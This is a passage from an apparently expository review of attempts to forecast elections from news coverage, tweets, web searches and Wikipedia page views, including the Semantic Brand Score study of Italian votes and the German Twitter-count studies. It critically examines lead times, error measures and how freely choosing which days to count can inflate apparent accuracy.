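
For the other three votes, Fronzetti Colladon calculated the SBS for each calendar week. Daily forecasts were less accurate and less stable. All three votes took place on a Sunday, so "one week before" refers to articles published 13 to 7 days before the vote. The lead time is 7 days from the last article, or 10 days from the middle of that week. "Week 0" is the Monday to Saturday just before the vote.

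In the referendum, voters rejected a constitutional reform that the prime minister, Matteo Renzi, had strongly promoted. The SBS forecast for "Yes" was 43.9% two weeks before the vote (an error of 3.0 points) and 42.5% one week before (1.6 points), but it was worse in week 0. The last polls had "Yes" at 47.35%, an error of 6.45 points, and the SBS was also more accurate than the polls further from the vote. "No" scored higher than "Yes" in all nine weeks, so it correctly predicted the winner each time.

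The success of the referendum forecast depended on which words the study counted. Renzi had linked the referendum to his possible resignation, and for most of the campaign the name "Renzi" had a higher SBS than either "Yes" or "No". In the general election, Fronzetti Colladon used leaders' names to represent their parties. If the study had counted Renzi's name towards "Yes" in the same way, it would probably have forecast a "Yes" victory in most weeks.

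The table gives the errors for the first round in Rome and for the general election. Each cell has the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), followed by the mean absolute error (MAE) in percentage points. Fronzetti Colladon left out minor candidates and parties and rescaled the other shares to add up to 100%. The four candidates kept for Rome won 92% of the vote, and the six parties kept for the general election won 90%.

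| Weeks before | Rome: polls | Rome: SBS | 2018: polls | 2018: SBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8.78% / 2.10 | 51.14% / 12.36 | – | – |
| 7 | – | 54.07% / 10.29 | 29.48% / 3.49 | 66.10% / 7.06 |
| 6 | 10.48% / 2.90 | 55.53% / 13.90 | 29.97% / 3.74 | 23.46% / 2.50 |
| 5 | 13.91% / 2.82 | 116.66% / 20.14 | 29.66% / 3.68 | 35.25% / 5.07 |
| 4 | 26.34% / 4.62 | 63.16% / 10.70 | 26.95% / 3.58 | 22.24% / 4.10 |
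| 3 | 23.92% / 4.30 | 72.38% / 12.12 | 26.10% / 3.38 | 31.95% / 5.95 |
| 2 | 21.95% / 4.05 | 32.15% / 5.62 | 25.63% / 3.36 | 29.88% / 5.73 |
| 1 | – | 14.75% / 3.00 | – | 19.76% / 3.97 |
| 0 | – | 33.81% / 5.49 | – | 26.42% / 4.22 |

In Rome, every SBS forecast from the eighth week before the vote to the third was less accurate than giving each of the four candidates 25%, which would have produced an MAE of 7.8 points. The SBS became useful only two weeks before the vote. One week before the vote, it ranked all four candidates correctly and missed each of them by about three points, but its error had nearly doubled a week later.

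In the general election, the one-week forecast was within about a point for four of the six parties and badly wrong for the other two. It gave the Five Star Movement 26.3% instead of 36.1%, and Silvio Berlusconi's party, Forza Italia, 27.3% instead of 15.5%. Forza Italia came fourth, but the SBS ranked it first, so none of the top four parties was ranked correctly. Fronzetti Colladon points out that Berlusconi's companies control television channels, newspapers and magazines, and suggests adjusting the score when a candidate is also a media tycoon. That seems sensible, but a forecaster would have to choose the size of the adjustment before knowing the result.

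### The comparison with polls

Fronzetti Colladon reports that one week before the vote, the SBS had a lower MAPE than the last available polls in every case. But he writes that the study's aim is "not to prove that SBS forecasts are better than vote intention polls", and that the polls' errors were often lower or similar in the weeks when both were available.

Those polls were a week older than the news, because Italian law bans their publication in the last 15 days before a vote. When both came from two weeks before the vote, the polls did better in Rome (a MAPE of 21.95%, against 32.15% for the SBS) and in the general election (25.63% against 29.88%). The SBS did better only in the referendum. Comparing newer news with older polls is reasonable for getting the best estimate during the ban, but it does not show that information appears in the news before it appears in polls.

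The result for the general election also depends on the error measure. One week before the vote, the SBS was more accurate than the last polls by MAPE (19.76% against 25.63%) but less accurate by MAE (3.97 points against 3.36), which is possible because MAPE gives so much weight to small parties. The SBS missed the two smallest parties by 0.08 and 0.13 points, and two of the largest by about 10 and 12. Fronzetti Colladon prefers MAPE because a five-point miss is more serious for a party with 1% of the vote than for one with 40%. That is fair if all parties matter equally, but most people look at an election forecast to find out who will win.

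An MAE of 3.97 points a week before the vote is high by the standards of polls elsewhere. Jennings and Wlezien found an average error of 3.3 points for polls 200 days before a legislative election. The figures are not strictly comparable, since Fronzetti Colladon left out the smallest parties, for which polling errors are usually smaller. Italian polls also performed poorly in 2018.

In Rome, polls from eight, six and five weeks before the vote were more accurate by both measures than the SBS was in its best week. Errors in a single election can be this irregular even for an established method like polling, so one good week is weak evidence of a method's accuracy.

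The news signal also fails the stricter definition of lead time, which requires a forecast to keep meeting the standard until the vote. Here the standard is a lower MAPE than that of the last polls. In both Rome and the general election, the SBS met it one week before the vote but missed it again in week 0, by 12 percentage points in Rome and by less than one in the general election. Updating the SBS on the eve of either vote would have made the forecast worse, and a forecaster could have avoided this only by knowing in advance to ignore the newest articles.

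It is also unclear how much the network adds to counting names. In the one-week forecasts and the run-off, the SBS was more accurate than prevalence alone, which is close to a count of mentions. But prevalence had the lower error in 11 of the 17 weekly forecasts for Rome and the general election, whether measured by MAPE or MAE. In its best week in 2018, six weeks before the vote, prevalence had an MAE of 2.31 points, lower than the SBS or the polls in any week.

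### Could the shared best week be a coincidence?

Fronzetti Colladon thinks that the one-week lead "does not seem to be a coincidence", because forecasts in all the votes with weekly data were worse both before and after that week. A rough calculation can test this. Suppose that the best week in each vote is random, with nine weeks to choose from in the referendum and in Rome and eight in the general election. The chance that all three votes share a best week, whichever it is, is

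8 × (1/9) × (1/9) × (1/8) = 1/81

or about 1%. This seems to rule out chance, but it assumes that a week two months before the vote is as likely to be the best as one near the end. Most forecasts improve as the vote approaches. If the best week is always one of the last three, the chance of agreement rises to 3 × (1/3)³, or 11%.

Besides, the three votes have the same best week only by MAPE. By MAE, the best week in the general election was six weeks before the vote, with an error of 2.50 points against 3.97 at one week, so only two of the three votes have the same best week. If all weeks were equally likely to be best, at least two of the three votes would match 31% of the time by chance. The parts of the SBS also had different best weeks in the general election. By MAPE, prevalence was most accurate six weeks before the vote and connectivity five weeks before. By MAE, neither the SBS nor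 any of its parts was most accurate one week before.

The calculation also assumes the method was fixed in advance, but Fronzetti Colladon tried several versions on the same votes, including daily and weekly forecasts, leaders' names and party names, and different ways of adding up the score. Reporting these trials is good practice, and most of the choices were made for sensible reasons. But choosing a version after the results are known makes the method look more accurate than it is. It may also have made the best weeks coincide more often, if some of the rejected versions did best in other weeks.

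Fronzetti Colladon offers a possible reason for the one-week lead, but calls it untested. Online articles may need time to spread and be indexed by search engines, so those published in the second-to-last week before the vote might reach the most voters. (Another suggestion is that the ban on polls improves the signal by reducing coverage of who is ahead.) The indexing idea requires a delay of about a week, which is long for news, and assumes that articles change votes rather than just reflect opinion. It also fits poorly with the SBS, which gives an unopened article the same weight as one with a million readers. Data on each article's web traffic, which Fronzetti Colladon suggests collecting, would show whether readership peaks that long after publication.

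A more direct test would first fix the names, search terms, formula and week, and then forecast a good many upcoming elections. Three votes in one country within two years, all measured the same way by the same person, are not enough to tell a real one-week effect from chance.

### News mentions and votes in other countries

Parties with more news coverage also win more votes in larger samples. Yasseri and Bright (2015), in *Wikipedia traffic data and electoral prediction*, counted newspaper articles that named each party in the week before the European Parliament elections of 2009 and 2014. Across 59 party results from Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain, the correlation between mentions and vote share was 0.84, but 0.52 among the smaller parties.

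As with polls, much of this correlation comes from the difference between large and small parties. Yasseri and Bright's model, based on a party's share of the news, whether it was new and whether it was in government, accounted for 73% of the variation in vote shares. The same news counts explained none of the variation in how far each party had risen or fallen since the previous election, where the adjusted R² was −2%. (This measure can be negative because it penalises a model for each variable it uses.) Fronzetti Colladon does not compare the SBS with the previous election's result, so some of its accuracy in 2018 may also reflect differences in party size.

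News coverage predicts results less well when fewer parties compete. *Wikipedia* (2020) found that a candidate's share of news coverage explained 30% of the variation in vote shares in US Senate races.

Counting mentions can also mislead a forecaster because being named does not always help a candidate. *Analyzing Mass Media influence using natural language processing and time series analysis* (2019) compared daily mentions with polls during the 2016 American presidential campaign. It found that Hillary Clinton's lead tended to be larger when *The New York Times* wrote more about either her or Donald Trump. The correlation was 0.66 for the *Times*, 0.43 for CNN and 0.25 for *USA Today*. Whether more coverage went with a larger or smaller Clinton lead depended on the news outlet, not on which candidate it named. A forecaster who converted mentions into votes would therefore have raised Trump's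 predicted share on days when he was doing worse in the polls.

Events can also draw heavy coverage without changing support much. In Brazil's 2018 presidential campaign, one of the two largest spikes in headlines came on 6 and 7 September, after an attacker stabbed Jair Bolsonaro. *News Progagation During the 2018 Brazilian Presidential Election*, a data project at New York University, shows only a slight rise in Bolsonaro's poll results afterwards.

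### Predicting the next day's betting price from the news

In *Reading the Markets*, Lerman, Gilder and colleagues (2008) describe an older system that learned which kinds of news help a candidate. It used morning newspapers to predict whether a candidate's price on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a betting exchange, would rise or fall that day. They tested it on the 2004 American presidential race, with about 50 articles a day. Each day, it trained on all the previous days before making its prediction.

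Lerman and colleagues tried four ways to represent the news, each more detailed than the last:

- The first just counted words.
- The second measured what was new, by comparing a word's share of the day's news with its average share over the previous three days. A debate that papers have discussed all week should no longer move the price.
- The third attached words to people. It used only sentences that named exactly one of the candidates or Iraq, and turned "scandal" in a sentence about George W. Bush into "bush-scandal".
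- The fourth used grammar to work out who did what to whom, since "Bush defeated Kerry" and "Kerry defeated Bush" contain the same words.

The fourth method did best in most of the markets. The system learned, for example, that John Kerry's price tended to rise when he accused someone and fall when someone accused him.

The system combined two predictors, one based on news and the other on earlier prices and trading volumes. Each day it followed whichever had earned more over the previous three days. Alone, the second predictor earned 13.6% of the profit possible with perfect foresight, compared with 9.1% for a rule that assumed the price would keep moving in the same direction. All four kinds of news features increased the profit, but daily counts of how often each candidate was named reduced it.

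The mention counts also show that a candidate's share of the news can be a poor forecast of the vote. In the contest for the Democratic nomination, newspapers named Howard Dean an average of 183 times a day, Wesley Clark 56 times and Kerry 43 times. A proportional split of the vote among the three would give Dean 65% and Kerry 15%, but Kerry won. Most of the articles about him appeared late in the race, when the outcome was already clear. In the general election, the daily averages were 520 for Bush and 485 for Kerry, and a proportional split would have been a good forecast.

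Lerman and colleagues found that their results improved when the system trained on articles from later days. They rejected that kind of test because a real forecaster would not have those articles yet. Their own results still benefit from some hindsight. The news half lost money on Hillary Clinton, Dick Gephardt and Joe Lieberman, and the published comparison leaves them out on the grounds that they received too little coverage. That may well explain the losses, but the system would be more convincing if its design had required a minimum amount of coverage.

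A system that predicts price movements one day ahead provides little evidence of how early the news can predict a vote, but it does suggest that the content of the news carries more information than the number of times a name appears. The SBS doesn't measure whether coverage is good or bad, and Fronzetti Colladon proposes adding a measure of tone, partly in the hope of predicting results earlier. According to Fronzetti Colladon, *The PredNews forecasting model* (Garcia, Silva and Correia, 2018) combines news with other online data to make predictions.

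### Later work with news databases

Language models have since made it easy to score the tone of thousands of articles. Chercheur and Bovafiz (2024), in *Leveraging AI and Sentiment Analysis for Forecasting Election Outcomes in Mauritius*, did this with 9,584 articles from two news sites. For each party, they subtracted the number of negative articles from the number of positive ones, divided by the total, and multiplied by the logarithm of the total so that heavy coverage would count for more. The articles span nine years but produce a single forecast of seat numbers, so the study doesn't show how the accuracy of such a signal changes as the vote approaches.

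Other recent projects use news to describe a campaign without forecasting its result. *Using GPT Models for Qualitative and Quantitative News Analytics* (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to score news about the American presidential race. The two candidates received very similar chances of election, although the tone of their coverage differed. According to the paper, the method is not meant to predict the outcome, partly because it ignores the state-by-state electoral system.

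*Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) uses close to 21,500 news items on the 2024 European Parliament election and 18,368 on the American election of the same year, all from Media Cloud, an open-source news database. It treats news mentions, polls and past results as separate benchmarks for judging how much attention search engines and language models give to each political side, so it doesn't assume that a party's share of the news should match its share of the vote.

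The SBS has been used more in business and economics. *Do media narratives shape foreign ownership?* (2024) applies it to news about African regions, and *Using the Semantic Brand Score to Evaluate the Impact of Online News* (Vestrelli and Fronzetti Colladon, 2025) applies it to retail sales. *Brand Intelligence Analytics* (Fronzetti Colladon, 2020) presents an app for calculating the score and also returns to politics, demonstrating the app on 50,000 articles about that year's Democratic presidential primaries.

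*Brand Network Booster* (2023) uses the same primaries to demonstrate a program for improving a brand's connectivity. It cites the Italian study for the claim that the week before a vote is the most informative, so its data are 508 articles from 25 February to 2 March 2020, the seven days before the Super Tuesday primaries. Those days correspond to week 0 in the Italian data, when the forecasts had already become worse.

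## Forecasts from social media, web searches and Wikipedia

Social media posts, web searches and Wikipedia page views come from the public rather than from news editors, so they could show a change of mood before journalists or pollsters notice it. Most of the research concerns Twitter (now X), where posts were short, public and easy to download. All the tests described here were done after the elections in question.

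*Using Social Media To Predict the Future* (Phillips, Dowling and colleagues, 2017) describes a study that used social media to predict when football matches would take place, to within eight hours and up to six days ahead. Another study used social media to predict the winners at the 2014 World Cup and did no better than chance in the early matches. These results suggest that posts can reveal in advance what fans already know, which includes when they plan to watch a match but not who will win. Voters know more about the result than fans do, since each of them decides one vote, but the people who post about politics are not representative of the electorate.

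### Counting tweets in Germany

The best-known test is of the German federal election of 27 September 2009. In *Predicting Elections with Twitter*, Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues (2010) collected 104,003 tweets from 13 August to 19 September that named one of the six parties in parliament or one of their prominent politicians. They used each party's share of all party mentions as the forecast of its vote share. The Christian Democrats (CDU), for example, had 30.1% of mentions (30,886 of 102,666) and won 29.0% of the votes cast for the six parties.

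Tumasjan and colleagues' forecast from tweet counts had a mean absolute error (MAE) of 1.65 points and put all six parties in the right order. They concluded that counting tweets comes close to the accuracy of polls. Jennings and colleagues found an average error of 1.84 points for polls one day before legislative elections, so 1.65 would be a very good result. The last tweet counted was from 8 days before the election, and the middle of the collection period was nearly four weeks before it.

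The result is surprising because about 4% of the users wrote more than 40% of the messages. Tumasjan and colleagues suggest that the large number of participants kept these heavy users from distorting the totals.

Jungherr, Jürgens and Schoen (2011), in *Why the Pirate Party Won the German Election of 2009*, repeated the test with tweets they collected themselves. They found 178,825 mentions for the same dates, 74% more than Tumasjan and colleagues, who did not explain exactly how they gathered theirs. The table compares both sets of counts with the vote, as percentages of the six-party total.

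| Party | Vote | Tumasjan and colleagues | Jungherr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDU | 29.0 | 30.1 | 28.6 |
| CSU (the CDU's Bavarian sister party) | 6.9 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| Social Democrats | 24.5 | 26.6 | 22.6 |
| Free Democrats | 15.5 | 17.3 | 17.2 |
| The Left | 12.7 | 12.4 | 12.7 |
| Greens | 11.4 | 8.0 | 14.2 |
| MAE | – | 1.65 | 1.51 |

The second forecast was slightly more accurate than the first. But the two sets of counts differ by 2.18 points on average, more than either differs from the result. The Greens had 8.0% of the mentions in one and 14.2% in the other, and their share of the vote happened to be about halfway between. The way researchers collect tweets can therefore change the forecast by more than its error.

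### Which parties to count

Jungherr and colleagues then added a seventh party, the Pirate Party, which had enthusiastic supporters online. It received 34.8% of the mentions but only 2.1% of the votes. The method would have predicted that it would be the largest party in parliament, and including it raised the MAE from 1.51 to 9.4 points. Predicting an equal share of the vote for all seven parties would have produced an error of 7.1 points.

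Tumasjan and colleagues could defend leaving out the Pirates by saying that nobody expected the party to enter parliament. Jungherr and colleagues answer that this knowledge probably came from polls, in which case the tweet count is not an independent method. A better defence would be to decide in advance to count only parties that already have seats, which would have excluded the Pirates without using polls. However, this rule would also exclude every new party that goes on to do well, and an early signal would be most useful for those parties.

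### Which days to count

Jungherr and colleagues also varied the dates, again leaving out the Pirate Party. All but one of their periods end on 19 September, eight days before the vote.

| Tweets counted | Number of days | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| 13 August – 19 September | 38 | 1.51 |
| 20 August – 19 September | 31 | 1.62 |
| 27 August – 19 September | 24 | 1.82 |
| 3 September – 19 September | 17 | 1.90 |
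| 10 September – 19 September | 10 | 2.17 |
| 17 September – 19 September | 3 | 3.34 |
| 13 August – 27 September | 46 | 2.13 |

The original dates gave the lowest error of the seven date ranges. Removing the oldest tweets made the forecast steadily worse, although newer tweets should better reflect how people are about to vote. Adding the last eight days also made the forecast worse.

These figures even put a lower limit on the error of the tweets from those eight days. A party's share over the whole period is an average of its earlier and later shares, weighted by the number of mentions in each part. The error over the whole period therefore can't exceed the same weighted average of the two errors. If the last eight days supplied a third of the mentions,

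2.13 ≤ (2/3 × 1.51) + (1/3 × late error)

so the late error is at least 3.4 points. It is above 2.13 whatever the proportion.

In Germany, tweets that stopped a week before the vote predicted the result better than tweets that ran up to it. The Semantic Brand Score was more accurate one week before the Italian votes than in the final days. This is odd for a signal of voting intentions, because predicting the future should be harder than describing the present. Phillips and colleagues therefore treat the accuracy of a nowcast as an upper limit on how well the same data can forecast. Last-minute campaigning may fill both sources with noise, or the earlier dates may have been lucky.

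The tweet counts still contained some information. *A meta-analysis of state-of-the-art electoral prediction from Twitter data* (Gayo-Avello, 2012) calculates that repeating the shares from the previous German election would have given an error of 3.75 points. The tweet counts from all seven periods had smaller errors than that if the Pirate Party is excluded.

### How a free choice of days creates a lead

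An analyst who knows the result can find a long lead time in a useless signal, because any signal that drifts from one side of the result to the other matches it at some point. Suppose that a party's share of tweets rises steadily from 20% forty days before the vote to 40% on election day, and the party wins 30%. The signal matches the result twenty days before the vote, so a study could report a lead time of twenty days, although the signal was 10 points too low at the start and 10 points too high at the end.

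The number of choices is also larger than it looks. From 13 August to the eve of the German election there are 45 days. A period can start on any of them and end on the same day or any later one, which gives

45 × 46 / 2 = 1,035

possible periods. The analyst can also include or exclude the Pirates, include or exclude politicians' names, and count either tweets or the people who wrote them. That makes 8,280 possible forecasts of one election. Many of them would be nearly identical, but the best could still be much more accurate than a typical one.

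Publishing the error for every period, as Jungherr and colleagues did for seven, lets readers see whether the chosen dates are typical. Fixing the dates before the election is better still, as the political scientist Mark Huberty did in later forward tests on US congressional elections.

### Tweets compared with a simple forecast

Gayo-Avello compared Twitter forecasts of six sets of elections with the simple rule of predicting the same result as last time. The research teams collected tweets for between a week and several months. The table gives the MAE in percentage points.

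| Election | Tweets collected | Repeating the last result | Counting tweets | Scoring their tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US president, 2008 | last 5 months | 5.86 | 15.87 | 13.10 |
| Germany, 2009 | 38 days, ending 8 days before | 3.75 | 1.65 | – |
| Six US state races, 2010 | last week | 8.85 | 17.12 | 7.58 |
| Ireland, 2011 | last 3 weeks | 6.26 | 5.58 | 3.67 |
| Singapore, 2011 | last month | 3.36 | 5.23 | – |
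| Dutch Senate, 2011 | last week | 2.38 | 0.89 | 2.00 |

Counting tweets was more accurate than the simple rule in three cases and less accurate in the other three. The length of the collection period does not explain the difference, since the lowest error from counting (0.89 points) and the highest (17.12) both came from teams that used only the last week of tweets. Some elections were also much harder to predict than others, so the column of tweet errors would be misleading on its own.

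Some of the better figures relied on polls. The Irish figure of 3.67 points came from a program trained on polls for the same election. The Dutch team also used polls, to correct its tone scores for the political leanings of Twitter users, but the corrected scores were still less accurate than a count of tweets.

The six American races show that picking the winner can be weak evidence of an accurate forecast. Counting tweets picked three of the six winners, and so did scoring their tone, but the two methods agreed on only two races. Counting picked the right winner in Kentucky with an error of 39.6 points, while scoring the tone picked the wrong winner in California with an error of 6.3 points. Gayo-Avello repeats a suggestion that forecasters should have to do better than always predicting that the incumbent will win, which is right about nine times out of ten.

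Counting tweets treats an insult as a vote, which scoring their tone should fix. Most of the early studies scored tone with a list of positive and negative words. During the 2008 election, a website called TwitVote asked Twitter users to announce their vote with a hashtag, and Gayo-Avello tested the word-list method on those users' earlier tweets. It was right about 88.8% of the people it classed as Barack Obama's voters, but only 17.7% of those it classed as John McCain's. Guessing a person's vote from the candidate they mentioned most often did worse than guessing at random.

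Mistakes about individual tweets cancel out over a large sample, as researchers had hoped, only if the method makes similar mistakes about each candidate, and here it did not. Gayo-Avello's forecast for 2008 wrongly predicted that Obama would win Texas. He found the ages of about 2,500 users in public records and gave each age group its proper weight, but this reduced the error only from 13.10 to 11.61 points.

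*I Wanted to Predict Elections with Twitter* (Gayo-Avello, 2012) lists eight flaws in the research. The first is that he found no paper that had predicted a future result. He also objects that researchers ignore people who stay silent and assume that every tweet is honest. In the Massachusetts Senate race of January 2010, a Republican group used fake accounts to spread attacks on the Democratic candidate, Martha Coakley. Such attacks increase the number of times a candidate is mentioned, so a forecast based on a simple count of mentions would wrongly show a rise in support.

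### Giving more weight to recent posts

A forecaster can keep all the tweets and give newer ones more weight, instead of choosing a cut-off date. Suppose a party has 600 of 1,000 tweets two weeks before the vote and 400 of 1,000 in the last week. A simple count gives it 50%. If each tweet from the last week counts double, its share becomes (600 + 2 × 400) / 3,000, or 46.7%.

Jaidka, Ahmed and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting elections from social media*, tried such weights on about 3.4 million tweets from general elections in Malaysia (2013), Pakistan (2013) and India (2014). The tweets run from nomination day to election day. They compared three signals, with and without the weights: the number of tweets, their tone, and the position of each party's supporters in the network of users. They report that it helps to account for how recent a tweet is.

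The benefit of weighting is consistent with the German figures, where dropping the older tweets increased the error. Weighting keeps the older tweets, so the forecast doesn't depend on just three days of data. But the benefit isn't evidence that tweets can predict a result long before the vote. If tweets become more informative as the vote approaches, a forecaster who has to stop two weeks earlier loses the most informative ones.

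The forecasts worked well for India and Pakistan but not for Malaysia, even though about 67% of Malaysians were online, compared with 15% of Indians and 11% of Pakistanis. A forecaster therefore could not have used the share of people online to tell in advance where the method would work. Language may partly explain the poor result in Malaysia. Jaidka and colleagues had no suitable word list for Malay, so when scoring tone they had to leave out the 77% of Malaysian tweets written in it.

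The most accurate signal in the three countries was tone scored by machine learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples instead of using a fixed list of words. Skoric, Liu and Jaidka (2020), in *Electoral and Public Opinion Forecasts with Social Media Data*, combined the results of many studies and also found machine learning more accurate, with an average MAE of 3.6 points compared with 6.4 for word lists. The studies covered different elections, so some of this gap may come from differences in how hard the elections were to predict.

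Over 157 estimates of vote shares, the mean absolute error averaged 4.8 points. Polls miss by only about four points on average 150 to 200 days before an election, according to Jennings and Wlezien. The comparison is rough, but it probably makes social media look more accurate than it is, because researchers are less likely to publish failed forecasts. Skoric and colleagues compare accuracy by method, type of outcome, platform, level of democracy and electoral system, but not by collection period, so their averages mix forecasts based on the last week of posts with forecasts based on several months of posts.

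### Web searches

The idea of forecasting elections from web searches came from other fields, and Gayo-Avello mentions well-known studies that used searches to forecast flu, unemployment and car sales. Searches about candidates are harder to interpret, because the person searching may be a supporter, an opponent or a journalist, whereas someone who looks up flu symptoms may well have flu. A search also has no tone to score when it contains only a name, as it usually does.

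The usual source of search data is Google Trends, which gives a whole-number index from 0 to 100 instead of the number of searches. The highest point in the period that the user selects is set to 100. An analyst can forecast a candidate's vote share by dividing that candidate's index by the total for all candidates. If candidate A has an index of 40 and candidate B has 30, A's forecast share is 57%.

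This scale creates a problem for anyone who tests lead times after the vote. Suppose those figures of 40 and 30 were available a month before the election, and searches on election day then reached ten times the earlier peak. An analyst who downloads the whole period afterwards will see about 4 and 3 for the same day. Because of rounding, the 4 could be anything from 3.5 to 4.5 and the 3 anything from 2.5 to 3.5, so A's share could be anywhere from 50% to 64%. For a fair test, the analyst has to request the data separately for each forecast date, leaving out everything later.

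Yasseri and Bright cite a 2011 paper by Lui, Metaxas and Mustafaraj on search volume and American elections as arguing that the successful forecasts reported up to then could easily have been luck.

### Wikipedia page views

Wikipedia shows most clearly when people start paying attention to an election. Yasseri and Bright tracked visits to the main article on the 2009 European Parliament election in 14 language editions. Traffic began to rise about a month before the vote, jumped a few days before it and fell even faster afterwards.

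They explain the late peak by comparing voters to shoppers. Looking for information takes effort, so people do it only when they need to. A person who always votes for the same party may never look it up. Someone who is thinking of switching has more reason to read about the alternatives, especially a new party, and can leave it until just before the vote. If this is right, page views will rarely predict the result far in advance, because most of the people who need the information won't have looked for it yet. Traffic starts to build in the last month, when polls are already close to their final accuracy.

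The theory also suggests that page views should show changes in support better than the level of support. Yasseri and Bright tested this on the same 59 party results from 2009 and 2014 that they had compared with news coverage. A party's share of Wikipedia visits in the week before the election was almost uncorrelated with its vote share (r = 0.05). In several countries the most-viewed party was a smaller or newer one that did surprisingly well, such as the British National Party in 2009 or Podemos in Spain in 2014.

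Page views were more useful for predicting how far a party would rise or fall, which news coverage had failed to do. Adding them to the news model raised the share of the variation that it explained from nothing to 24%. For an opposition party, the model is

change in vote share = −6.45 − 0.03 × news share + 0.40 × Wikipedia share

with all shares in percent. A party with 20% of the news and 30% of the page views would gain about 5 points. For a new party, the model adds 5.29 points but reduces the weight on Wikipedia from 0.40 to 0.15, which gives a gain of only 2.7. A new party attracts many readers who are merely curious, so each visit is worth fewer votes.

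That correction might still be too small. Yasseri and Bright included only parties that won more than 5% of the vote in at least one of the two elections. A party like the German Pirates, with a great deal of attention and 2% of the vote, would be left out. A forecaster doesn't know which new parties will pass 5%, so page views would probably exaggerate their chances more often than the model suggests. Yasseri and Bright also tested the model on the same elections they had fitted it to. They measured party page views only in the final week, so their results don't show whether page views would have worked a month earlier.

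Page views may be better at predicting turnout. Yasseri and Bright compared 2009 with 2014 and found that countries where visits to the main election article had grown more tended to have larger increases in turnout. The correlation was 0.72, but only after they removed Germany and the Czech Republic, two exceptions for which they had no good explanation.

The 2020 paper *Wikipedia* combined page views with television coverage, incumbency and each candidate's perceived chances in the US House and Senate elections of 2016 and 2018. It largely confirmed that page views are related to results. It notes that surprisingly few peer-reviewed studies had used page views to predict elections.

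A peak in page views is hard to interpret during the campaign. It may mean that voters are considering a party, that the party is new, or that its leader is in trouble. Social media posts contain opinions, which page views don't, but the people who write them also react to one another. Phillips and colleagues describe how users of Reddit and other sites tried to identify the Boston Marathon bombers in 2013 and settled on an innocent man. Thousands of posts can repeat one mistake, so a large peak may contain little independent information.

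### Loss of access to data, and recent reviews

Other researchers need the original posts to check whether a lead depends on the choice of days. In 2017, Phillips and colleagues already considered true replication nearly impossible because of obstacles to sharing data. Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023, and in August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram. A researcher without an old archive or a large budget can no longer do what Jungherr and colleagues did. Wikipedia page views and Google Trends remain free, so researchers can more easily test them on many elections and at many points before the vote.

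The field depended heavily on Twitter. Maruyama and Digiampietri (2026), in *From Digital Data to Electoral Forecasts*, reviewed 80 studies published between 2020 and early 2025, and Twitter accounted for 53 of the 66 uses of a social media platform. They attribute this partly to how easily researchers could download tweets. The number of studies has not clearly fallen since researchers lost that access, with 6 in 2022, 14 in 2023 and 15 in 2024, although some of the later ones may use tweets collected earlier. Social media made up 80% of data sources in 2024 and 43% in early 2025, but the second figure comes from only seven studies.

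A method that worked with tweets would need new tests if researchers replaced the lost data with posts from another platform. Maruyama and Digiampietri cite a 2024 survey in which 59% of X users used it for politics, compared with 36% on TikTok and 26% each on Facebook and Instagram. About 20 of the 80 studies also raise concerns about whether accounts or posts are genuine.

The newer studies are also hard to compare with polls. Only 27 of the 80 report an MAE, and 21 compare their forecasts with the result without a numerical measure. Reported "accuracy" can mislead, because it may refer to how often a program correctly recognises the tone of a tweet. Maruyama and Digiampietri give the example of a program that was right about 92.9% of texts, which does not show whether it can predict an election. They classify the studies by how many kinds of data and how many methods each one uses, but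 not by how many days before the vote each one makes its forecast.

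## Whether online signals move before the polls do

A signal that never predicts an election result could still be useful if it showed changes in opinion before the polls did. This kind of lead is easier to study than lead time before the vote, because a campaign has only one result but may have hundreds of polls. In the best-known study, *Validation of Twitter opinion trends with national polling aggregates*, Bovet, Morone and Makse (2018) found that opinion on Twitter was ten days ahead of the New York Times poll average in the 2016 American presidential campaign. However, a poll average reflects past opinion, so almost any measure of current opinion will seem to lead it.

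### Two ways to estimate a lead

The simpler method is to shift one series against the other. With *L* for the lead in days,

poll(t) = a × signal(t − L) + b

The analyst picks a value of *L*, finds the *a* and *b* that bring the signal closest to the polls, and records the error or the correlation. The analyst repeats this for other values of *L* and takes the one with the best fit as the lead. The constants *a* and *b* account for the different scales of tweets and polls.

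The other method, named after the economist Clive Granger, tests whether the signal's past improves a prediction that already uses the polls' own past:

poll(t) = c + α₁ poll(t − 1) + … + αₚ poll(t − p) + β₁ signal(t − 1) + … + βₚ signal(t − p) + error

If the *β* terms reduce the error by more than chance would, the signal "Granger-causes" the polls. The analyst then swaps the two series to see whether the polls also help predict the signal. Despite its name, the test shows only whether one series helps predict the other, as a falling barometer helps predict a storm without causing it.

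Granger's test is usually harder to pass than a test of correlation, because a signal must improve on predictions made from past polls alone. A poll average changes so slowly that yesterday's figure already predicts today's well, so a signal can match the polls closely without improving the prediction.

### Tweets about jobs and about Obama

In *From Tweets to Polls* (2010), O'Connor, Balasubramanyan and colleagues analyzed a billion tweets from 2008 and 2009. For each day, they divided the number of tweets containing "jobs" and a positive word by the number containing "jobs" and a negative word. They compared this ratio with Gallup's daily poll of economic confidence, dating each poll by its last day of interviews.

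Averaged over 30 days, the ratio had a correlation of up to 0.79 with the poll, and the match was better when the tweets preceded the poll. But the correlation depended heavily on the choice of word. It was only 0.10 with "job" instead of "jobs", and 0.07 with "economy". The best time shift between the tweets and the poll was also unclear with averages over 7 or 15 days, because two different shifts each lined up a different hump in the tweets with the poll. A campaign with only a few turning points can cause the same problem, even with many days of data.

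O'Connor and colleagues also tried to forecast the Gallup poll 30 days ahead, training only on earlier data. Forecasts based on tweets had a correlation of 0.775 with the poll, compared with 0.804 for forecasts based on the poll's own past results. Using both raised the correlation only to 0.810.

The largest lead was over the University of Michigan's monthly survey of consumers, which best matched tweets from a period ending 50 days earlier. O'Connor and colleagues expected some lead because the survey covered the whole month but they dated it to the month's end. Leading this slow survey didn't require social media data, since Gallup's poll also led it, by 20 days, and correlated with it much more strongly than the tweets did (0.86 against 0.64).

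The results for elections were worse. Over the 2008 campaign, the tone of tweets about Barack Obama had a correlation of −0.08 with his support in the polls. An informal study by Lindsay had found that the tone of Facebook posts led one tracking poll between June and October, with a correlation of 0.57. O'Connor and colleagues got 0.44 with their own measure and the same poll, but only with different time shifts. The evidence for a lead in 2008 therefore depends on which polls, months and time shifts the analyst uses.

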